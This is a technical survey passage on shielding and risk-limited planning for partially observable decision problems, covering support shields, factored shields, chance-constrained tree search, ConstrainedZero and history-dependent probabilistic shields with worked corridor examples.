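If two beliefs have the same support, either both are winning or neither is. Take a policy π that wins from belief b, and let f(s) be the probability that π fails if the run starts in state s. From b, the policy fails with probability Σₛ b(s) f(s). Because π wins from b, this sum is zero, and none of its terms is negative, so f(s) = 0 for every state in the support. π therefore also has zero probability of failure from any other belief with the same support. Similarly, the average probability of reaching the goal is one only if it is one from every state in the support.

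The argument does not work for a chance constraint. Whether Σₛ b(s) f(s) is at most 0.05 depends on b, so a probabilistic shield has to track the belief itself.

The same argument shows that if a support is winning, so is every smaller support inside it. Junges and colleagues use this to store only the largest winning supports. But the union of two winning supports can be losing. A robot can win if it knows the pit is on the left or if it knows the pit is on the right, but the two cases need different policies, so it may lose if it doesn't know which side the pit is on.

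Supports are not enough for every kind of rule. Belly and colleagues give an example in which the rule requires the system to eventually stop visiting a bad state. The system is certain to reach that state, but no observation ever reveals it, so the support settles at {good, bad}. One natural way of scoring mixed supports then counts the rule as satisfied, although no policy can satisfy it.

### The corridors, with and without an inspection

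The corridor example has four reachable supports, assuming the robot notices a fall: {pit left, pit right}, {fallen}, {across} and {stopped}. Step 2 deletes {fallen}. Entering either corridor could lead to {fallen}, so at the start the robot can only look or stop. Neither action gets the robot across, so step 4 deletes both the starting support and {stopped}. The winning region then contains only {across}, where the robot has already finished, and the shield allows no action at the start. If the rule is only to avoid the pit, the starting support stays in the winning region, and the robot may look or stop.

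Suppose the robot can now make a close inspection that always identifies the correct corridor. This adds the supports {pit left} and {pit right}, both of which are winning because the robot can enter the corridor without the pit. The starting support is also winning, because a close inspection always leads to one of these two supports.

| Support | Look | Inspect | Enter left | Enter right | Stop |
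|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pit left or right | allowed | allowed | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| pit left | allowed | allowed | blocked | allowed | blocked |
| pit right | allowed | allowed | allowed | blocked | blocked |

The shield blocks stopping because stopping ends the run short of the goal. Once an inspection has found the pit on the left, a noisy reading of "right" has no effect, because the support no longer includes a pit on the right. But if the inspection were wrong even once in a million times, the support would never shrink and the region would be empty again.

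Noisy sensors can have the same effect in larger problems. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) tested a support shield on a grid with 50 states and three noisy observations, and the agent got stuck in 98 to 99 percent of runs. On the paper's aircraft taxiing benchmark, no support was winning.

### Fairness and slow progress

A shield does not make the agent choose a useful action, so the robot in the table above could keep looking forever. Junges and colleagues therefore also require the agent to be fair, meaning that if a support keeps recurring, the agent must keep trying every action the shield allows there. They prove that a fair agent behind a reach-avoid shield reaches the goal with probability one.

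For an agent that takes every allowed action with probability at least p, the proof uses the fact that there are finitely many combinations of a true state and a support. From each one, some sequence of at most m allowed actions can lead to the goal. If every possible outcome of an action has probability at least β, each stretch of m steps reaches the goal with probability at least (pβ)ᵐ, so the probability of failing in every stretch is zero.

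This gives no useful deadline. With four allowed actions at each step, the chance of picking a particular sequence of 20 actions at random is about one in a trillion. Even in the corridors, a robot that inspects on only 1 percent of steps takes 100 steps on average to do so, and 37 percent of 100-step training episodes would end without an inspection.

Carr, Junges and colleagues give the example of a fair policy that takes every allowed action with positive probability. Such a policy is fair if the probabilities stay above a fixed level, but many learning agents explore less as training goes on. If the robot inspects with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, it has a 1/2 chance of never inspecting. A trained agent that always takes its highest-rated action may not be fair either.

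### What the model has to contain

For an avoid rule, the model must contain every transition that can really happen, but it may also contain transitions that cannot. These extra transitions only enlarge the supports, which makes the shield stricter. Carr, Junges and colleagues prove the requirement as a theorem, but the sentence introducing it in their paper reverses the condition, requiring every transition in the model to be real.

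A reach-avoid rule requires the model to have exactly the real set of transitions, though the probabilities can be wrong, because an extra transition may be the model's only route to the goal. For example, if the model includes a transition in which pushing opens a door that is really locked, the belief support in front of the door counts as winning, and the shield lets the robot push forever. The robot still never enters a failure state, so only the guarantee of reaching the goal is lost.

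Reach-avoid shields are harder to justify for a real machine than shields that only avoid failure. An engineer who is unsure whether a wheel can slip can include slipping in the model as a precaution if the shield only has to avoid failure. If the shield also has to reach a goal, the engineer must be sure that the wheel does sometimes slip, because the route to the goal may depend on it.

### Finding the region without listing the supports

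Step 1 of the construction quickly becomes impractical. If each state produces one fixed observation, all states in a support produce the same observation, so a model in which n_z states produce observation z has at most Σ_z (2^{n_z} − 1) supports. This bound still grows exponentially with the size of the largest group of states that share an observation.

Junges and colleagues avoid the list by using a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values of variables that make a set of logical constraints true. They build on *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, which searches for policies with little or no memory. For a policy without memory, the solver chooses which actions the agent may take after each observation and marks the states that the agent could then visit. The constraints are:

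- Every observation has at least one action.
- No failure state is marked.
- If a state is marked, so is every state that the chosen actions could lead to from there.
- Every marked state has a number, and unless it is a goal state, some chosen action can lead from it to a state with a lower number.

The last constraint gives every marked state its own path to the goal, as step 4 requires. If the solver finds a solution, the marked states that share an observation form a winning support.

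Many winning supports require a policy with memory, so one search is not enough. Junges and colleagues describe a maze with three dead-end passages that look the same inside. The middle one leads to the goal and the outer two lead to traps. A robot that knows it is in one of the outer passages must go north, but in the middle passage it must go south, and a policy without memory cannot do both. The solver first finds a policy for a robot that starts in one of the top corners. The algorithm then adds this policy to the model as a shortcut, a single action that means "follow the known policy from here". The robot in the outer passage can then go north and switch to the known policy.

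The algorithm keeps adding shortcuts until the solver finds no new winning supports. It may miss some, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but not unsafe. Junges and colleagues compared the algorithm with a standard model checker that computes the full region from a compressed description of all the supports. They set limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

| Domain and grid width | States | Observations | Supports | Satisfiability search | Model checker |
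|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, 6 | 37 | 4 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 s | 6 s |
| Obstacle, 8 | 65 | 4 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 s | out of memory |
| Refuel, 6 | 270 | 36 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 s | 219 s |
| Rocks, 6 | 816 | 74 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 s | out of time |
| Avoid, 7 | 13,021 | 8,584 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 s | out of time |

The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty. The Obstacle grid has only 65 states but as many supports as the Avoid grid, which has 13,021 states, because the robot in Obstacle observes only whether it is on a trap or at the exit.

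### Shields in deep reinforcement learning

Carr, Junges and colleagues were the first to combine these shields with deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks to choose actions. They tested five learning algorithms (DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE) in six gridworlds. In Obstacle, Refuel, Evade and Avoid, the agent has to reach a place without hitting traps, running out of fuel or meeting other robots. In Intercept, it has to catch a robot before the robot escapes, and in Rocks, it has to collect valuable rocks and leave dangerous ones. Each shield took between 2 and 167 seconds to compute.

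For REINFORCE, trained for 5,000 episodes, they report these violations, averaged over the six domains:

| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

According to the caption, these figures are violations per episode, but an episode can contain at most one. The figures during learning make sense if they count how many of the 5,000 training episodes ended in a violation, which would mean the unshielded agent failed in 63 percent of them. It is less clear how many episodes the figures after learning cover, so they are best used only to compare the four settings.

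The zeros follow from the proof, because the shields came from the same models that simulated the domains. They show that the software worked, but not whether a designer could model a real machine accurately enough.

In the switch-off experiments, the agent trained with the shield for 1,000 episodes, and then the shield was either removed at once or applied with a probability that fell gradually from one to zero. After a sudden removal, the agent had little experience of the actions that the shield had been blocking. With a gradual removal, it occasionally took such an action and learned from the penalty. Part of the difference between 1,867 with sudden removal and 27 with gradual removal must come from the shield still being active some of the time, but the gap after learning, 502 against 5, is also large. Even with gradual removal the figure stays above zero, so removing the shield gives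 up the guarantee. Carr, Junges and colleagues suggest removing it where entering some of the forbidden states would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

Shields also often sped up learning, because unshielded episodes tended to end in failure before the agent found any reward. In Obstacle, an agent choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the goal after about 47 steps with one. Giving the unshielded agent the list of allowed actions as an input was much less effective than enforcing the list.

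The shield helped less in Evade, because many of the actions it blocked were very unlikely to cause a collision. A random agent reached the exit in about 1 percent of episodes without the shield and 8 percent with it.

In Refuel, the shield could make performance worse. The rover needs some luck with its movements to reach the goal before its fuel runs out, and the shield sends it back to recharge whenever bad luck could strand it, so it may need several attempts. With very short episodes, the shielded rover never reached the goal, while an unshielded one often took the risk and got there in under 13 steps. The shielded rover caught up when the episodes were longer.

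### Splitting the model into parts

One way to handle larger models is to split them into parts and compute a small shield for each. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, for example, divide a grid into quadrants. Each part also includes the states just outside it that a single action could reach, which are treated as endpoints. Each shield tracks which states in its part are possible, and the agent may take an action only if every shield allows it.

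They prove that this combined shield keeps the agent out of the failure states if the parts together cover every state. For a reach-avoid rule, they give each part the intermediate goal of crossing into a neighbouring part that leads towards the final goal, but their theorem does not cover this case.

Under the theorem, the agent can also get stuck. If the agent may be in either of two parts, and one shield allows only "left" while the other allows only "right", the agent has no allowed action. Treating border states as endpoints causes a similar problem. A shield may let a car cross the border at a speed that is safe in the shield's own part but too high for the car to stop in the next one.

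Computing the shields in parts was much faster for the larger grids. For an Evade grid with 10,368 states, the time fell from 1,510 to 213 seconds. An Intercept grid with 49,235 states took 4,601 seconds in parts, while the computation for the whole model timed out. The largest model with a listed size is about five times as large as the largest one solved whole, which is less than the two orders of magnitude improvement in environment size that Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu describe.

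During training, the combined shields allowed no violations, but 75 percent of runs succeeded, compared with 90 percent for a single shield. After training, both reached 95 percent. The unshielded agent has the same violation counts as in the earlier paper, 3,153 and 1,023, although that paper used six domains and this one used four. The counts were probably carried over, so they are not independent evidence.

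Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, also split the model, but use the shields in a planner. The planner, POMCP, simulates many possible futures from the current belief, arranges them in a tree, and takes the action with the best estimated return. For a building with several rooms, they construct a "factored shield" by first computing the winning region of the room that contains the goal. The places where the robot can safely enter that room then become goals for the neighbouring rooms, and the process repeats until nothing changes. Unlike the theorem for combined shields, their proof covers reaching the goal as well as avoiding failure.

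The factored region can be smaller than the region for the whole model. In one of the paper's examples, each move takes the robot one cell forward, or two if it slips. The robot is just inside a room, where moving on could take it into an obstacle. It can stay safe by repeatedly going back through the doorway and returning, until a slip takes it one cell further into the room, where it can continue. But the two rooms' regions would have to rely on each other, so the algorithm never adds either.

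Sheng and colleagues tested nine models. Computing a shield for the whole model exceeded their one-hour limit on three, including a model of a rock-collecting robot with 1.2 million states. The factored shields worked for all nine. No shielded planner entered an unsafe state in ten runs per model, while the unshielded planner did so 1.9 times per run on the largest model.

The return depends heavily on how the planner uses the shield. If the planner only checks its current action against the shield, its simulations can still include blocked actions later on, so it may value an action for a future that the shield will not allow. On the largest model, the average return was −119 with this approach, 540 when every simulated action was checked, and 1,008 with no shield. On a smaller rock-collecting model with about 37,000 states, the returns were 407, 1,092 and 1,013 respectively, so checking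 every simulated action gave a higher return than using no shield.

Ten runs are too few to establish safety by themselves. A planner that entered an unsafe state in a quarter of its runs would still avoid unsafe states in all ten about 6 percent of the time. The proof does not fully make up for the small number of runs, because the planner represents its belief with particles and takes the support from them. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that the particles may miss an unsafe state, and start with 10,000 to make this unlikely. In the corridors, though, after five agreeing readings, 10,000 independent samples would still miss the pit's less likely position 84 percent of the time, and the shield would then let the robot enter. Carr, Junges and colleagues avoid this error by using the model's transitions to track the support separately from the particles.

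## Planning within a limit on the probability of failure

A support shield never lets the corridor robot enter, no matter how many readings agree. If the designer allows an execution risk of 0.05, the robot can enter once its readings indicate that a fall is unlikely enough. A planner for this task has to track the full belief and add up the risk over all possible futures of the run.

### Adding up the risk of a run

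The recursion that Santana and colleagues derived lets a planner compute execution risk one belief at a time. Let b(F) be the probability that the agent is in a failure state now. A run fails either now or, if not now, later:

er(b, π) = b(F) + (1 − b(F)) · Pr(failure later | no failure now).

To work out the last factor, the planner removes the failure states from the belief and rescales the rest:

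b̂(s) = b(s) / (1 − b(F)) for s outside F, and b̂(s) = 0 for s in F.

Let a be the action that π chooses. For each observation o that could follow, the planner updates b̂ by Bayes' rule and obtains a new belief b̂ₒ. Averaging over the observations gives

er(b, π) = b(F) + (1 − b(F)) Σₒ Pr(o | a, b̂) er(b̂ₒ, π).

At the last step of the run, er(b, π) equals b(F), so the planner can start there and work backwards. The agent doesn't need to know whether it has survived. Removing the failure states only ensures that the sum counts each failed run once, at its first failure.

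Suppose the robot has to cross the same pair of corridors twenty times and the pit stays where it is. The robot looks until one side leads by two, then uses the other corridor for every crossing. The first crossing carries a risk of 0.0122. If the robot survives it, the pit cannot be in that corridor, so the other nineteen crossings add no risk and the execution risk for all twenty is 0.0122. A planner that still believed the pit might be there after a safe crossing, and treated the crossings as independent, would get 1 − (1 − 0.0122)²⁰ = 0.22. That would be correct if each crossing used a separate pair of corridors, but here it is about eighteen times too high.

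Many hazards lie between these two cases. Suppose a wheel is cracked with probability 0.1, and a cracked wheel breaks on each trip with probability 0.5. The first trip has a risk of 0.05. A wheel that survives it is cracked with probability 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, so the second trip has a risk of 0.026. Over twenty trips the execution risk stays just under 0.10, because only cracked wheels break. Treating the trips as independent, each with a risk of 0.05, gives 0.64.

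### Discarding plans that are already too risky

RAO*, the planner of Santana and colleagues, searches forward from the current belief. It builds a tree in which each belief branches into the available actions, and each action branches into the observations that could follow. For branches that it has not yet expanded, it uses a lower bound h(b) on the execution risk, a number that no policy starting from b can beat. It can discard action a under a limit Δ if

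b(F) + (1 − b(F)) Σₒ Pr(o | a, b̂) h(b̂ₒ) > Δ,

because the action would then break the limit however well the agent behaved afterwards.

Zero is always a valid lower bound on the probability of failure, but it lets the planner discard few branches. A tighter bound is the lowest risk the agent could achieve if it saw the true state from then on, since extra information cannot raise that minimum. Suppose a car is moving so fast that it would certainly crash on ice, and the road is icy with probability 0.1. Even a driver who knew whether the road was icy could not bring the risk below 0.1, so a planner with a limit of 0.05 can drop this branch without looking further ahead.

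RAO* finds the best deterministic policy for a fixed number of steps. Santana and colleagues tested it on restoring a power supply and on autonomous science agents.

Discarding branches is not enough, because the remaining branches share one limit, so whether an action is acceptable after one observation depends on what the robot would have done after another. In a simpler version of the corridor example, the robot looks once and then either enters the corridor that the reading favours or stops. Entering carries a risk of 0.10 after either reading, and each reading comes up half the time, so each reading after which the robot enters adds 0.05 to the execution risk. With a limit of 0.05, the plan may have the robot enter after "left" or after "right", but not after both.

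When they introduced their belief condition, Zhitnikov and Indelman also pointed out that earlier pruning rules check only a necessary condition, so an action can survive pruning and still violate the chance constraint. Stopping the search early is risky for the same reason, because the lower bounds on risk make unexpanded branches look safer than they are. Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues constructed an example in which RAO*, stopped early, can choose a policy with a risk of 3/4 when the limit is 2/3.

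Their own planner, RAMCP, solves a linear program over the part of the tree it has explored. It counts an outcome as bad if the total discounted payoff is below a chosen threshold. The program's variables are the probabilities of reaching each history and taking each action there. The expected payoff and the probability of a bad outcome are both linear in these variables, so the program can divide the allowed probability of a bad outcome optimally between branches, including by randomising actions.

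### Sampling the tree under a limit on average cost

Examining every possible observation quickly becomes impractical. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the planner POMCP, samples possible futures instead and can stop at any time. Each simulation moves down the tree, favouring actions with a high estimated value or few visits. When it reaches a new belief, it adds that belief to the tree and estimates the value from there, for instance by following a simple policy to the end, then averages the result into the estimate for every action on the path.

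In 2018, Lee and colleagues extended this kind of search to POMDPs with a limit on expected cost. Their planner subtracts λ times the cost from the reward. It raises the weight λ when the estimated cost is above the limit and lowers it when the estimated cost is below.

In the corridor example, stopping such a search too soon can leave the robot with a rule that breaks the limit. Suppose each look carries a penalty of 1 and a fall carries a penalty of λ. If λ is below about 16, the best rule is to enter on a lead of one, with a risk of 0.10. If λ is slightly above 16, the best rule is to wait for a lead of two, with a risk of 0.0122. With a limit of 0.05, λ moves back and forth around 16, and the risk stays within the limit only on average over many adjustments. If the search stops when λ is 15, the robot can end up entering on a single reading, with a risk of 0.10.

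Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, object mainly that such planners guarantee the limit only once the search has converged, which takes infinitely long. To save time, the planners also adjust the penalty weight after a single simulation, when the estimates it depends on are still poor. A high weight can slow the search further because it makes the combined reward vary more between simulations.

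Applying the limit only at the root of the tree is another fault, because the planner then evaluates futures that a replanning agent will not follow, as with the rover that changes tunnels after detecting rocks. Ho and colleagues correct this by applying the limit after every history, and their planner respects it within whatever tree it has built so far. However, the planner needs upper and lower bounds on the reward and handles only discrete problems. For continuous problems, Jamgochian and colleagues have the search choose between ready-made behaviours rather than single actions. This gives some protection when the search stops early, but somebody has to design the behaviours and ensure that each respects the limit locally.

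### Learning to predict failure

ConstrainedZero, by Moss and colleagues, limits the probability of failure directly and uses a neural network to estimate the probability of failure beyond the point where the search stops. It extends BetaZero, a POMDP planner that adapts the methods of the game-playing program AlphaZero.

The network receives summary statistics of the belief, typically the mean and standard deviation of each state variable. This comes to two numbers in the simplest test problem and 510 in the largest. The network's three output heads estimate the expected return, the probability of choosing each action, and the probability of failure during the rest of the run.

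Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the planner uses the current network to play many simulated runs. At every step it records the belief, how strongly the tree search favoured each action, the return that followed, and whether the run failed at that step or later. In the second, the network learns to predict these records. The failure labels come from complete runs in which the agent planned afresh at every step, so the failure head learns the risk of the agent's behaviour under replanning. This avoids much of the mismatch that arises when a planner applies its limit only at the root.

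During the search, each visit to a belief b and action a produces an immediate failure probability p, which the model supplies, and a later failure probability p′, which comes from deeper in the tree or from the network. The search combines them as

p + δ(1 − p)p′,

where δ is an optional discount, and averages the results over visits to get F(b, a). It then chooses among the actions for which F(b, a) is no higher than a working limit, using estimated return and an exploration bonus.

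Each belief b in the tree has its own limit Δ(b), which starts at the designer's target Δ₀ and changes after every visit. If F(b, a) is above Δ(b), the limit rises by η(1 − Δ₀). Otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀. The search then clips Δ(b) to the range between the lowest and highest values of F among the actions tried at b, and uses the larger of Δ(b) and Δ₀.

Moss and colleagues tested the planner on three problems. In LightDark, an agent on a line has to stop within one unit of the origin, but it can measure its position accurately only near a light ten units away. In the second, an aircraft has to avoid a collision. In the third, an operator has to inject carbon dioxide underground without leaks. Each entry below gives the failure rate over 100 random seeds, followed by the average return.

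| Method | LightDark, target 0.01 | Collision avoidance, target 0.01 | Carbon storage, target 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 0.01; 13.07 | 0.00; −0.74 | 0.05; 2.62 |
| Trained with a fixed limit | 0.66; 27.47 | 0.03; −1.00 | 0.69; 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 0.01; 1.86 | 0.32; 0.00 | 1.00; 6.87 |
| Policy head without search | 0.01; 12.88 | 0.00; −0.86 | 0.06; 2.45 |

On LightDark, Moss and colleagues also ran BetaZero with failure penalties from 10 to 1,000. ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of return and safety than any of these runs, without penalty tuning. The last row suggests that most of the benefit comes from training. Searching at run time raised the LightDark return from 12.88 to 13.07, an increase smaller than the standard error.

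A failure rate of 0.01 over 100 seeds means one failure. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.03 would have about a one in five chance of failing at most once in 100 runs, so the true rate could be three times the target. The gap between 0.01 and 0.66 is far too large to be due to chance.

The fixed limit does so badly on LightDark partly because an agent that ignores it gets about twice the return of a careful one. Stopping at once near the origin sometimes succeeds, the reward for an early success is barely discounted, and this version of the problem has no penalty for failure. Moss and colleagues attribute the failures to a rigid limit that doesn't depend on how actions turn out. Another likely cause is that the planner multiplies an action's score by one if the action meets the limit and by zero if it doesn't. When every action is over the limit, all the scores are zero and the planner's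 choice is arbitrary.

### Independence and the moving limit

The formula p + (1 − p)p′ resembles the execution-risk recursion, but p′ is computed from the ordinary belief, which is not conditioned on the agent's survival so far. Moss and colleagues state the underlying assumption that immediate and later failure are independent. For repeated crossings of one corridor, this assumption overstates the risk and makes the agent too cautious. It can also understate the risk. Suppose a robot has to cross twenty bridges, exactly one of which is rotten. Each bridge has a 0.05 chance of being the rotten one, so assuming independence gives a total risk of 0.64, even though the robot is certain to fall.

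Two of the three test problems cannot reveal this error. In LightDark the agent can fail only when it stops, and in the aircraft problem a collision can happen only when the time to collision reaches zero. In both problems p is zero until that point, so the formula returns p′ unchanged. The discount δ can also understate risk. With δ = 0.95, a failure that is certain ten levels down the tree counts as a probability of 0.60 at the root.

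Another concern is that the moving limit could settle at 0.02 or 0.5, even with a target of 0.01. Its update comes from adaptive conformal inference, a statistical method for keeping prediction intervals right a chosen fraction of the time. With this target, each estimate above the limit raises it 99 times as much as an estimate below the limit lowers it. Ignoring clipping, the limit settles where 1 percent of the estimates exceed it, so the target determines how often estimates exceed the limit but not the limit's value.

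Clipping ensures that the agent always has at least one permitted action. If the safest action tried so far has an estimated risk of 0.3, the limit rises to at least 0.3. A strict planner would have no permitted action here, and taking the safest one may well be sensible. But the limit can stay high after the reason for raising it has gone. For the published results, Moss and colleagues set η to 0.00001, so each estimate below the limit lowers it by 0.0000001. If more simulations show that one of the actions is quite safe, the limit would still need about 2.9 million further visits to fall from 0.3 to 0.01, unless clipping lowered it sooner. Until then, the search can also choose the riskier actions at that belief. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the limit may lead to deviations from the target.

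The belief summary loses information about unlikely states. For example, two LightDark beliefs can both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. One is a normal distribution, which puts the agent more than one unit from the origin with probability 0.0009. The other puts the agent almost exactly at the origin with probability 0.99 and three units away with probability 0.01, which makes stopping about twelve times as risky. The failure head receives the same mean and standard deviation in both cases, so it outputs the same estimate. The search calculates the immediate risk from the full belief, so this error affects only the estimate of later risk.

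### Requiring every future belief to be safe enough

Zhitnikov and Indelman's 2024 planner does not need to average risks. It uses the strictest form of their earlier belief condition, with ε = 0, which requires the probability of being in a failure state to be at most δ in every belief the agent could reach over the next L steps. Because a single belief can violate this condition, the planner checks each new belief as it searches down the tree and deletes the action that led to a violation as soon as it finds one.

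It also removes that action's past simulations from the averages further up the tree. Suppose that at some later belief the only safe action is worth 10, while a dangerous one is worth 100 and accounts for 30 percent of the visits. The average is then 37, although the agent will get only 10. A planner that uses this average would choose the path to that belief over an alternative that is actually worth 20. In the journal version of the paper, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2025) prove that without removing these simulations, dangerous actions can distort the choice even as the search converges. They raise the same objection to ConstrainedZero, in which an action may look safe at first and become too risky as the estimates improve, while its earlier simulations stay in the averages. Their 2024 preprint had credited ConstrainedZero with keeping dangerous actions out of the search.

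The planner tests each belief twice, after the action and again after the observation. The probability of failure before the observation is the average of the probabilities after it, over all possible observations. If this average is above δ, at least one possible observation must lead to a belief whose probability of failure is above δ, even if the search has not sampled it. In the earlier example, one of three equally likely observations leaves the agent with a 0.9 chance of being unsafe and the other two leave it safe. A search that samples one observation misses the bad case two times in three. The average risk is 0.3, so the test before the observation always detects the bad case when δ = 0.2 but never when δ = 0.4, which is why the planner still needs the second test.

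Zhitnikov and Indelman keep two versions of each belief. They use the ordinary one to calculate rewards. For the one used in the safety test, they delete the particles that have entered a failure state and resample the rest back to full number before moving on. This conditions the belief on survival, as the execution-risk recursion does.

Zhitnikov and Indelman describe their guarantee as holding at any time with respect to the tree that the search has built so far, so it does not cover observations the search has missed. If a dangerous observation has probability 0.05 and the search has sampled ten observations, there is a 60 percent chance that the tree does not contain it, and the test before the observation may not reveal the danger either. More searching fills such gaps, but if the agent's movement has unbounded noise, the search will eventually sample an unsafe future for every action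 it tries and delete all those actions. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore assume bounded movement, arguing that a robot cannot teleport. They also require the search to try a safe action first, such as staying still.

A variant of the algorithm provably converges, with an error probability that falls exponentially as the search continues. In simulated tests, the planner chose much safer actions than a baseline with an average-cost limit, even after very few search simulations, and also obtained better returns.

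### Why a filter cannot simply enforce a risk limit

A designer can attach an all-states shield to any agent, and the shield never interferes with one that is already safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield that enforces a limit on the probability of failure can have both properties. The paper covers visible states, but the one-look version of the corridors also shows the problem.

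Suppose the limit is 0.05, the reading is "left", and the agent proposes to enter. If the agent would have stopped after "right", its execution risk is 0.05, so the shield should not interfere. If it would have entered after either reading, its risk is 0.10, so the shield must block it after at least one reading. The shield cannot tell these two agents apart after "left", because they have behaved identically. If it allows entry after "left", it must block entry after "right", which interferes with a third agent that enters only after "right" and is also within the limit. Heck and colleagues use a five-state model with the same structure, and show that for every limit strictly between zero and one there is a model in which no shield is both safe and free of needless interference.

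Designers have often used a simpler rule, called a δ-shield, which blocks any action that raises the lowest achievable risk by too much. Because the rule is applied to each action separately, several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Heck and colleagues propose shields that take the history into account.

- An optimistic shield calculates the total risk as if the agent would take the safest actions in every branch that did not occur. It never blocks an agent that is within the limit. In the corridors it allows entry after either reading, so the true risk can reach 0.10.
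- A pessimistic shield calculates as if the agent would take the riskiest actions in those branches. It always keeps the limit, but in the corridors it never allows entry. In the experiments it allowed no more than an ordinary all-states shield.
- A saturated shield divides the risk between the branches in advance. It might allow entry after "left" and never after "right", or entry with probability one half after each. It keeps the limit, and allowing any further policy would break it.

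Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm that finds one directly, so they build towards one step by step. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions and go through a log of choices that agents have made. They add each choice to the shield if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would permit still meets the limit. The order matters because adding a useless choice early can use up some of the allowed risk and leave too little for a useful one later.

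An online version needs no log. It runs an episode under the current shield, then adds whatever choices it can from that episode before starting the next. Adding choices during an episode would be unsafe, even though each intermediate shield is safe. In the corridors, a run with the reading "left" would add entry after "left" and use it at once, and a run with the reading "right" would do the same for "right", so the robot would enter in every run.

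The experiments used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent, and an agent that acted at random. For each shield, the table gives the failure probability, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed.

| Task and agent | Limit | All-states shield | δ-shield | Built online | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy | 0.05 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% |
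| Corridor with a pit, greedy | 0.10 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% | 0.100; 20% |
| Large drone delivery, greedy | 0.20 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% | 0.200; 74% |
| Small drone delivery, random | 0.05 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0; 72% | 0; 72% |

This version of the δ-shield limits the added risk rather than the ratio. In the first row it blocks nothing, and the agent fails almost ten times as often as the limit allows. In the third row it is safer and more permissive than the new shields, but nothing guaranteed that beforehand. The new shields use nearly all of the permitted risk when the agent is greedy, as expected of shields that block as little as possible. They achieve almost nothing for the random agent in the last row, probably because that agent seldom repeats a history and the shields learn only about histories they have encountered. In most cases the shields built from a log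 came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps.

Ayton and Williams (2018), in *Vulcan*, had taken a stricter approach for planning with visible states. They give each run a risk score of its own, defined so that the average score over all runs equals the execution risk. If every run's score is within the limit, the average must be too. One score with this property is zero for a run that fails and

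1 / ((1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)) − 1

for a run that survives steps with risks r₁ to rₙ. For a single step with a risk of 0.1, the score is 0.111 in the 90 percent of runs that survive, which averages 0.1 as required. A planner can check this score on one path without knowing what the agent would do on the others. In exchange, branches can no longer share the limit. Entering a corridor after one reading scores 0.111, so a limit of 0.05 forbids it even for a robot that would have stopped after the other reading.

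The impossibility result also applies to hidden states, since a model with visible states is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state. The step-by-step construction can also work if the designer replaces states with beliefs. A finite model has finitely many reachable beliefs over a fixed number of steps, and the safety argument stays the same. But the construction needs the lowest achievable risk from every belief that is not yet in the log, which is hard to compute when the state is hidden. A designer can instead use the risk of a known fallback, such as stopping, as long as the agent follows that fallback whenever the shield blocks it. The shield will then be stricter than necessary but still safe. Progress would probably also be slower, because noisy observations increase the number of possible histories. For example, twenty readings with two possible values each can produce more than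 a million histories.

### Hazards that the particles miss

All these methods depend on b(F), which a particle filter can only estimate. ConstrainedZero uses 500 particles for LightDark. If a hazard has probability 0.001, the chance that none of 500 independent samples contains it is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61 percent, in which case the planner computes a risk of zero. In the other 39 percent of cases, the estimate is at least 0.002, because each particle counts for 1/500. With a limit of 0.001, the planner would therefore allow or forbid the same action depending on which particles were drawn.

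It takes about 4,600 particles to reduce the chance of missing this hazard to 1 percent, and about 100,000 to estimate its probability with a standard error of a tenth of that probability. Real filters usually need more, because resampling copies some particles and drops others, so the samples are not independent.

A planner can also miss more common hazards. If an action has a true risk of 0.02 and the limit is 0.01, a risk estimate from 500 independent particles will fall within the limit 6.5 percent of the time. Comparing many actions makes such errors more likely to affect the planner's choice. With ten such actions and separate samples for each, there is a 49 percent chance that at least one appears to meet the limit. If the risky actions also bring the highest rewards, the planner will then choose one that appears to meet it.

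The filter can deliberately place more particles in hazardous states and give each a smaller weight, but only for hazards the designer has anticipated. If 250 of the 500 particles are in the hazardous states, each with a weight of 0.000004, the estimated probability of the hazard is 0.001, and the hazard does not disappear from the estimate by chance.

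## Predictive control when errors are bounded

A particle filter can miss a hazard because it holds only a sample of the belief. If the system's errors are bounded, a controller can instead keep a set that contains every state consistent with its readings, and accept only plans that are safe for every state in the set. This is the all-states condition applied to continuous states.

Controllers of this kind usually rely on model predictive control (MPC). At every step, an MPC controller searches from its current state estimate for the sequence of N actions that minimizes an objective while keeping the predicted states within their limits, where N is the horizon. It carries out only the first action, then plans again from the next estimate. For a cart that has to reach a target, the objective might be the squared distance to the target plus the squared movement, summed over the N steps.

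Plain MPC can break a limit for two reasons. Its predictions leave out the errors, so the optimal plan often runs up to the limit, where a small gust can push the cart past it. The plan also covers only N steps, so it can end with a vehicle one metre from a wall and still at full speed.

### Every position the readings allow

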